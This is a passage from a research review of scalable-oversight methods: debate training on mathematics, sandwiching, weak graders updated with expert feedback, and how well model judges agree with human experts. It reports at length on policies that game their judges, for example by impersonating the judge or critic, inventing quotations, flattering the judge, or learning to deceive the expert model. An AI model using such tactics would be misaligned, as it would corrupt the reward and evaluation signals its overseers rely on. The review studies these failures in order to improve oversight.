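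Most earlier experiments measured the judge's accuracy, not the quality of the answers that training produces. Many used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues, but let only the debaters see the passage. In some of these experiments, debate helped the judge more than consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, which suggests some of it came from debaters quoting useful evidence. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters against copies of themselves and found that judges became more accurate. But the experiment assigned each debater a side, so it could not show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers.

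Hiding the passage also makes the stand-in less like the tasks it stands in for. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, gives the example of asking an AI for a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader can have the whole report and still not understand the science well enough to check it.

### Debate training on mathematics problems

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could read the whole problem and solution, but the policy became more capable than the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

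Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. In the first, the baseline, the same judge read only the solution. In the second, a program rewarded final answers that matched the answer key, which gave an approximate ceiling on performance. Only this second kind used the key in training.

They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers it rejects, then:

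MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, and then learns to fool the judge without getting any better at mathematics. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 63 | 69 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 6 | 27 |
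| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 24 | 3 |
| Average reward | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 87% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The judge still gives the right verdict 72% of the time, but only because most answers are correct. Accepting every answer would score 70%. The MCC shows that the judge can now barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The baseline showed a similar pattern. The reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. The generator learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*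 (2026) also finds model judges easy to exploit on GSM8K, a set of simpler mathematics word problems.

With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The peak accuracies on problems held out of training were:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| Answer key (ceiling) | 77.30% |

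Kenton and colleagues calculate the performance gap recovered from these peaks:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

A score of zero here means doing no better than the best point in ordinary training with the judge, a more demanding baseline than the untrained policy. But the gap is less than five percentage points, and the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

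Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that debate's accuracy lasted than how high it peaked, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Comparing peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice. However, debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and partly because only half of each batch trained the generator.

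When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy that learns that a judge favors confident career advice could exploit this in every conversation.

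They also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one, as developers often do when collecting human preferences. In this preliminary test, the policy exploited the judge even faster than in the baseline, because the judge chose partly for reasons other than correctness. Asking the generator to write in short numbered steps, which should have made its solutions easier to check, led to a lower peak and a faster decline.

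### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate worked only because Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for exceeding the limit. All three limits gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training by default leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

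Even with the limits, the critic did not learn to review solutions honestly. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded because it got no reward for doing so. It found real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and demanded in capital letters that the judge reject a solution.

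When the judge could not reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations too.

A 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle mistake. Choosing a limit is also harder without an answer key. A developer could see that the critic was winning nearly every debate about career advice, but could not tell whether it won because the advice was bad or because the judge liked long critiques.

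Kenton and colleagues discuss similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model judge. The generator's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy. At the start, the policy could already solve most problems and the judge could already assess most solutions, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited the policy's private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two experiments also differed in their models and in how much of the network could change during training.

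In one of their tests, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic fabricated errors throughout training and made the judge less accurate, but the generator improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. This is possible because a judge that rejects many good solutions can still help the generator improve, provided it rejects bad ones more often. A study that reports only the judge's accuracy may therefore give the wrong impression of the quality of the answers.

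### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested only whether a critic helps a judge label answers correctly, and did not include training. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A model stronger than the judge proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with it. The study compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer unopposed.

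They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognizing correct answers and another for recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores poorly. They also estimated how often the judge worked through the problem for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
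|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points. This is the error that rose sharply in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Adding a second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the gain there did not come just from giving the judge more to read.

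Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, but five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more. Their follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that the successful pairings also improved on mathematics and describes the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

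They recommend testing both conditions before using debate to assign rewards. This is straightforward on code and logic puzzles. For career advice, a developer could run the first test only on a stand-in task.

Elasky and colleagues also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and further exchanges made no difference. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a reply helped, but that finding concerned a deliberately weakened judge during training. Elasky and colleagues say their experiment cannot show whether longer debates are useful for training.

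### Claims that rest on many pieces of evidence

A critic can point to the wrong line in a short solution, but the case that an AI system is safe may rest on hundreds of claims. The original debate proposal included a method for arguments this large. One debater splits the main claim into smaller ones, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to settle.

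*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of this method known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so hard to examine that the opponent cannot find the flaw, even when both debaters know there is one. The problem has arisen in practice as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to have the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true. The first debater must then show that a particular estimate is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the opponent wins, so the first debater gains nothing by hiding it.

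*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules and illustrates them with a review of published research. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 relevant papers are sound and support it. A debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the debater's 66 papers must be unsound or fail to support the claim. An opponent that checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding such a paper, and ten random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time.

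If the debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and the opponent would have to check all 50. Under these rules, the opponent can instead win by objecting that the argument depends too much on small errors. Li and colleagues argue that this rule is reasonable for fuzzy questions, since nobody should trust a conclusion that rests on many uncertain judgments and would change if one of them were wrong. However, some true claims will lose because every argument for them is this sensitive to small errors.

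The guarantees depend on a person correctly answering yes or no to the final small question. They help with arguments that are too long to check, but not with judges who share a mistaken belief. If a reviewer accepts the doubtful assumption behind all ten of the safety papers described earlier, asking the reviewer about one paper picked at random will not reveal the problem.

There is little evidence yet about how these rules work in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the version with probability estimates on long texts with checkable answers. They report that the players' incentives were misaligned even after they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

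### Debates about questions with no agreed answer

Researchers cannot measure how often the judge is right about a moral dilemma, but they can measure how often each debater wins, whether the judge changes sides, and whether debaters argue for the position they would otherwise hold.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also some disputed matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked each of four language models every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer. All four models had fairly settled views on the remaining 145, so the experiment provides less evidence about dilemmas on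 which models change their answers.

In some of the debates, a model read a description of the judge before choosing which side to defend. Carro and colleagues wrote these descriptions to conflict with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might read that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. Models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, and rarely switched without a description. The real judge, a smaller model, was instructed to be objective and did not play the character, so the switching shows only what the debaters expected to be persuasive. This switching resembles the sycophancy that Anthropic found in conversations about personal guidance.

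All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but another possible explanation is that the judge already agreed with those views. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues infer that its prior views mattered a good deal. The judge and the debaters are all language models trained on similar text, so they may hold many of the same opinions. Measuring the judge's view before each debate, as Carro and colleagues recommend for future work, would help to separate these explanations.

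Another of their results shows that the choice of measure matters. They gave a separate model pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's own view and one against it, and asked which was clearer, more relevant and better supported. The model tended to prefer the arguments against the debater's view, although these won fewer debates. If the questions had correct answers, researchers could check whether winning or high ratings went with being right more often, but they cannot tell which measure is the better guide on a moral dilemma.

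Researchers can detect some of a judge's faults without correct answers. When debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in all but one of the matchups. This is a fault because the right answer to a dilemma doesn't depend on who speaks last. Researchers can also test whether other irrelevant changes affect the judge's decision, such as rewording the question or swapping the order of the options. These tests can show that a judge is unreliable, but a judge can pass them all and still be consistently wrong.

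### Changing people's minds when the answer is known

Belief change is easier to interpret when researchers know which beliefs are true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. There were ten narrower questions on each of ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and "mirror life", and each question offered one true and one false statement. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, which made them more likely to choose the false statement.

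The experiments involved 507 people. Those who judged a debate alone were 41.3% accurate before the debate and 57.6% accurate after it. Accuracy among those who heard a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Because the two groups began ten points apart, debate looks better when we compare their changes in accuracy than when we compare their final scores, which differ by about nine points. People who read a debate still chose wrongly between two statements more than 40% of the time.

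Combining people's votes after a debate worked better. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% in groups that weighted each vote by the person's confidence. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who were at least 85% confident, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained.

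Results for model judges were mixed. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several model judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did.

In other experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs. Debate then reinforced Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief, making the model slightly more accurate when the belief was true and slightly less accurate when it was false. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's assigned belief was false, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instruction to hold a belief may not affect a model the way a belief formed over years affects a person, so these results are weak evidence about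 how prejudice affects judges. They do give a reason to doubt that a small model can replace a human judge in a debate experiment without changing the result.

These debates involved no training, so neither debater was adapting to its audience over thousands of attempts. The gains among people therefore show that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but not that it would keep doing so against a policy that had learned what people find convincing.

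### Finding errors and weighing values

In every study here that measured accuracy, one side was defending a mistake or the judge had to decide whether there was one. Some advice contains mistakes too. If a model tells a user to resign, a critic might point out that it overlooked the notice period or assumed savings the user never mentioned, and the judge can check both objections against the conversation. Good results on mathematics and code are some evidence that debate would help with this kind of advice, especially if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks the objections.

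Suppose the advice contains no factual mistake, and the generator and the critic disagree only about how much financial security the user should give up for more satisfying work. The critic still earns its reward by winning, so it has an incentive to stress whichever consideration moves the judge most. The judge can test an objection in mathematics by working through the step, but here it can only decide how much weight the objection deserves, and the user might weigh it differently. Kenton and colleagues warn that, without an objective answer, a model judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk.

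A high score on hidden-answer questions is therefore weak evidence about whether debate would improve this kind of advice. A debate about the advice itself would be closer to the target, but it would have no reference verdict, so the win rate could rise because the advice improved or because the debaters got better at flattering the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training on fuzzy tasks with a small policy and a small judge, and using a more powerful model judge that is kept out of training as a substitute for the truth. Researchers would then have a score to follow, but that score would only be another model's opinion.

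## Experiments in which a stronger model plays the expert

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a powerful model's judgments in place of the truth. This resembles sandwiching, in which specialists grade work that non-specialists can't grade themselves. In the original version of sandwiching, the specialists were people.

### Sandwiching with human experts

Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, with health advice as the main example. GPT-3 had probably absorbed more information about illness than the people who answer health questions on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. No simple automatic signal would reward it for giving the best advice it could.

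Cotra proposed picking a task on which a model's abilities lie between those of two groups of people. Researchers then look for ways to help the less able group reproduce the judgments of the more able group. For example, people who barely know French might try to train a translation model to the standard that bilingual people would reach. Her list of suitable tasks included advice and story-writing.

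Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned this into a procedure in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then examine the result and compare it with what their own careful supervision would have achieved. The researchers revise the method and try again, looking for one that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be there to catch mistakes on a real target task.

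In Bowman and colleagues' first, simpler test, participants did not train the model, and answer keys took the place of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering specialized exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. But only five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well without help. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided, while the other four scored 57%.

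Sandwiching also needs a group whose judgments there is good reason to treat as correct. For translation, bilingual readers can be that group. An expert on "Should I leave my job?" would have to understand both the labour market and what this user wants from work, which few people other than the user know. Two equally capable groups can also disagree about how far a model should defer to the user's wishes.

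### A model in the expert's place

A single training run can need 100,000 verdicts, far more than most human experts could give. Ye and Benton therefore used a stronger model as the expert in two settings.

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-8B, a small open model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Substitute expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | A 1,000-word story on a topic of one to five words | A 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on a proposal in AI alignment research |
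| Prompts for training and testing | 500 and 150 | About 300 and 60 |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points out of 100 | 18 points out of 100 |

The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer, then scored it from 0 to 100. Its instructions already contained some opinions about what makes an answer good. For stories, they described logical coherence as desirable and clichés and explicit philosophical musings as undesirable. For research plans, they defined 50 as the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 as that of a world-class one.

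During most of the training, a weaker grader supplied the rewards. This grader was the same kind of model as the policy, so the policy was not more capable than its supervisor, whereas in Cotra's design it would be. Ye and Benton also departed from that design by using the expert's feedback to improve the weak grader as well as for scoring. Their experiment is about experts who can judge the work but have too little time, and it does not test whether people can supervise work they don't understand. The equivalent for career advice would be a good careers counsellor who could assess any reply but has time for only a few thousand.

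### Updating the grader during training

One group of methods left the weak grader's network unchanged and gave it better instructions. The main version worked as follows:

1. The policy writes new answers, and the expert grades a sample of them.
2. A model as strong as the expert studies ten of these answers, along with both graders' comments, and writes a rubric (a list of criteria) for the weak grader. It repeats this to produce 10 or 20 candidate rubrics.
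3. Ye and Benton select the three rubrics that bring the weak grader's scores closest to the expert's, as measured by the advantage correlation, and combine them.
4. The policy trains against this grader for 50 steps.
5. The expert grades 100 new answers. If their average score has not fallen significantly, the policy continues training. Otherwise, the process returns to step 1.

They stopped when quality fell because over-optimization was hard to reverse. Most of the expert's work went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimization, and little into the examples the rubrics were based on.

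The other group of methods fine-tuned (further trained) the weak grader to reproduce the expert's written gradings. This took 3,000 to 20,000 gradings at the start, because training on a small number made the grader agree less with the expert. Ye and Benton then added new gradings every 250 to 800 steps, whether or not quality had fallen.

The table shows the performance gap recovered, with direct training on the expert's scores as the ceiling.

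| Source of reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with updated rubrics | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Weak grader with example gradings for each prompt | About 35% | No improvement |
| Weak grader fine-tuned on the expert's gradings | About 80% to 100% | 100% |

Even the method in the first row depended on the expert, whose scores showed when to stop. On stories, the rubric method used about 3,000 expert gradings, roughly a fiftieth of the number direct training needed. Fine-tuning closed about 80% of the gap with as few as a twentieth of the gradings direct training needed, and all of it with a third. On research plans, fine-tuning closed the whole gap with a tenth.

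The expert's critiques mattered more than its scores. In the story setting, Ye and Benton also trained a grader to predict only the scores, using as much data as their largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimized against this grader within 200 steps after every update. A grader trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. This is probably because many features of a story could explain a score of 60, while a critique identifies the ones that did. If this holds for advice, a counsellor's time would be better spent explaining what is wrong with a few replies than rating many.

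The timing of the feedback mattered too. Ye and Benton trained new policies from scratch, each with a fine-tuned grader from a different round. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. The expert's feedback apparently has to cover the kinds of answers that training produces. Giving the expert answers on which the two graders disagreed, or on which the weak grader was inconsistent, worked no better than picking answers at random.

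### What the stories predicted about research plans

A researcher who had run only the story experiments would have correctly predicted that, when training a model to plan research, the original weak grader would lead to over-optimization within a few hundred steps, and that fine-tuning the grader would work much better than rewriting its instructions.

On stories, rubrics recovered about four times as much of the gap as the original instructions did, but on research plans they were no better than the instructions. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks would therefore have been wrong about rubrics on the other. Over-optimization was also more sudden on research plans than on stories, and further updates often failed to bring the grader closer to the expert.

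The cause of these differences is unclear, because the task, the policy and the expert all changed together. Ye and Benton suggest that a more intelligent grader may benefit less from explicit guidance. Having Haiku write stories and Qwen write research plans would help separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and results varied noticeably between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. They consider this variation small compared with the differences between methods, which is plausible for the gap between 35% and 100% but not for the gap between 35% and 39%. The stories therefore identified the best kind of method for research plans but were a poor guide to the others. One pair of tasks cannot show how often that happens.

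The score also measures "research judgment" only by how good a plan looks to Opus 4.5. A plan can look rigorous and still produce an uninformative experiment.

### Supervision through small questions

Non-experts may also struggle to say what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who ask an AI system to build a website but cannot write a professional specification for it. The system divides the request into a tree of topics and asks the user to choose between or rank a few options on each. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system revises the remaining topics based on the user's answers, and a strong model then writes the specification.

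To score the result, Zhou and colleagues created specifications for 37 existing websites and treated each as what a user secretly wanted. A model judge calculated the share of the specification's requirements that the new document met.

| Model writing the specification | No questions | Open conversation | Small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
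| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Compared with asking nothing, small questions improved the score by 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. The study's headline figure, a 54% improvement for Gemini, is higher because it compares small questions with open conversation, which produced worse specifications than asking nothing.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. They penalized it for each "don't care" and gave it no other reward, so the training signal came entirely from the non-expert. With GPT-5 writing the specifications, the score rose from 0.616 to 0.629. It reached 0.659 when they added rewards based on the hidden specification, so the non-expert's signal alone produced less than a third of the total gain.

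This training lasted only about 60 steps. In the experiment with eight planted biases described earlier, no policy began exploiting its judge before step 68. A longer run might teach the model to avoid "don't care" answers by asking only about features that everyone wants.

Models played almost all the human roles. DeepSeek-R1 played the user, with access to the hidden specification and instructions to behave like a non-expert. Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions where human annotators had agreed, and it gave the annotators' answer 68% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 were unsuitable for the role because they would not say "don't care" or "don't know" as a non-expert would. One real non-expert used the system on ten cases, and scores again rose as that person answered more questions.

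A similar system could ask someone thinking of quitting their job about their savings, their family and what they dislike about the work. But the website experiment assumes that a complete set of wishes already exists and the system only has to draw it out. Someone undecided about a job may still be working out what they want, in which case there would be no hidden document to compare the advice with.

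### How closely models agree with experts

In the story setting, Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. This noise is a minor problem because it changes the average over 150 stories by less than half a point. Consistent differences between the model and a human expert matter more because averaging does not remove them.

Several recent studies of research ideas find that good model judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, though it did less well at judging whether an idea was sound, which was also the hardest question for the experts. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked people with relevant degrees to choose the better of two research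 reports. A model judge agreed with an individual's choice 68% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 58% of the time, but the study used only ten pairs of reports.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between two experts' scores, and of 0.51 to 0.59 between its three best judges' scores and the experts' average. These figures are not quite comparable, because an average of two scores is less noisy than either score alone. If a third expert's scores correlated at 0.56 with those of each of the other two, they would correlate at about 0.63 with the average. By this measure, the judges were slightly worse than a third expert would have been.

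The largest study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had much less favourable results. Scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on puzzles from their own recent papers. Across 25,139 sets of ratings, no model judge's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any question. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the model judges placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale.

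The judges in that study, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, were older and weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which may explain part of the difference. The scientists also knew the subject of each hypothesis unusually well. If that matters more, a model may be a reasonable substitute for a general reviewer but a poor one for the person who knows the problem best, who is often the user when the task is career advice.

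A separate weakness of Ye and Benton's experiments is that they set the ceiling by hand, because longer training made the answers repetitive. The expert's scores could not reveal this repetition, since the expert grades one story at a time and does not compare it with the policy's stories on other topics. Every percentage in their results depends on where they set the ceiling. If they had stopped the story training at a gain of 31 points instead of 39, a method that recovered 80% of the gap would have recovered all of it.

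### Faults the expert shares with the policy

All these comparisons with human experts used answers that had not been optimized to score well with the judge. After such optimization, a policy may fool even the "gold" judge, as noted earlier. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that whether this happens can depend on what the training judge has learned. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the expert and trained smaller judges on its grades.

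Policies trained against judges that had learned only the expert's scores soon over-optimized, as in Ye and Benton's experiment. The expert gave very high ratings to policies trained against judges that had also learned its reasoning, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that these policies had learned to deceive the expert. The same outputs deceived a different model judge on a public benchmark that includes creative writing.

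A policy can also benefit from mistakes it shares with the expert without learning to deceive it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

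Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The two correlations in this example come from the study, which tested 15 open models. Using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs. Taking the expert from a different company is therefore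 a weak safeguard, and a more accurate expert should help more. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. This error may affect Ye and Benton's results on research plans more than those on stories, because Haiku and Opus are both Anthropic models, while Qwen comes from another company. The size of the error is unknown.

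The study by Bao and colleagues gives more direct evidence of a shared taste. Model judges rated AI-generated hypotheses as considerably more novel than the scientists' own, but the experts' ratings did not support this preference. Training a model against such a judge could strengthen the taste.

A panel of substitute experts might not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

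Cotra foresaw part of this difficulty. One of her rules of thumb for choosing projects was "If you're not dealing with humans, it probably doesn't count". A model expert makes it affordable to compare many training methods, and researchers can reject early any method that over-optimizes against even this expert's scores. To test whether the remaining methods improve the work, researchers could restore the last step of Bowman and colleagues' procedure by asking human experts to grade a sample of the finished answers.

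## Creative writing judged by readers and reward models

Having people grade finished stories takes fairly little time and expertise. A model writes a thousand-word story in under a minute, and a person reads it in about four. Almost anyone can say which of two stories they preferred, whereas grading a research plan takes years of training.

Like the job question, stories have no answer key, so a policy can learn the weaknesses of whoever judges them. The damage, including padding, is often easy to see. Literary experts in Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues' *Art or Artifice?* (2023) said they told AI stories from human ones by their clichéd or meaningless metaphors, characters who appeared and vanished without affecting anything, and words and phrases that recurred from story to story. A researcher who suspects that training has gone wrong can find out by reading twenty stories. She would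 learn less from twenty pieces of career advice, because the worst fault might be something the model left out.

### How far readers agree

Researchers take their reference judgments of fiction from internet forum votes, paid crowd workers, or professional writers, critics and editors. If readers within a group agree no more often than chance, they have no shared taste for a reward model to learn.

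Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had three professionals with some background in creative writing compare 500 pairs of stories, one from a model before training and one from the same model afterwards. All three judges agreed on 70.8% of pairs. On the rest, two of the three agreed, so only one of the three possible pairings of judges matched. The average agreement between two judges was therefore 70.8% plus a third of 29.2%, or about 80.5%. The judges chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree 58.4% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives about 0.221/0.416, or 0.53, close to the published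 0.55.

Other studies scored stories individually instead of comparing them in pairs. In Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams's *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), experienced assessors rated 65 short stories on ten qualities. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 48 stories. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), people and models rated the same 431 stories. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) gives the figures for *Art or Artifice?* and for a scale of "psychological depth".

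| Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Three professionals comparing pairs | Kappa 0.55 |
| Experienced assessors, 65 stories | Weighted kappa 0.48; total scores correlate at 0.58 |
| Literary experts, 48 stories | Kappa 0.41, from 0.27 to 0.66 on individual questions |
| People rating psychological depth | Krippendorff's alpha 0.72 |
| Two psychology graduate students with writing experience, 431 stories | Intraclass correlation 0.62 to 0.90 |
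| Three model judges, the same 431 stories | Intraclass correlation 0.86 to 0.94 |

The rows use different formulas, so small differences between them mean little. People agree well above chance when judging fiction, but much less than they would when checking arithmetic.

The models in the last row agreed with one another more closely than the two students did, but this doesn't make them better judges, because models can agree by making the same mistakes, as the earlier studies of shared errors showed. According to the survey, the scores of three older models in *Art or Artifice?* had almost no correlation with the experts' verdicts. On psychological depth, the correlation between models and people averaged 0.51.

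### Experts and other readers

Agreement within a group does not show that different groups want the same thing. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, list studies that reached conflicting conclusions about AI writing:

| Who judged | Human writing used for comparison | Which they favoured |
|---|---|---|
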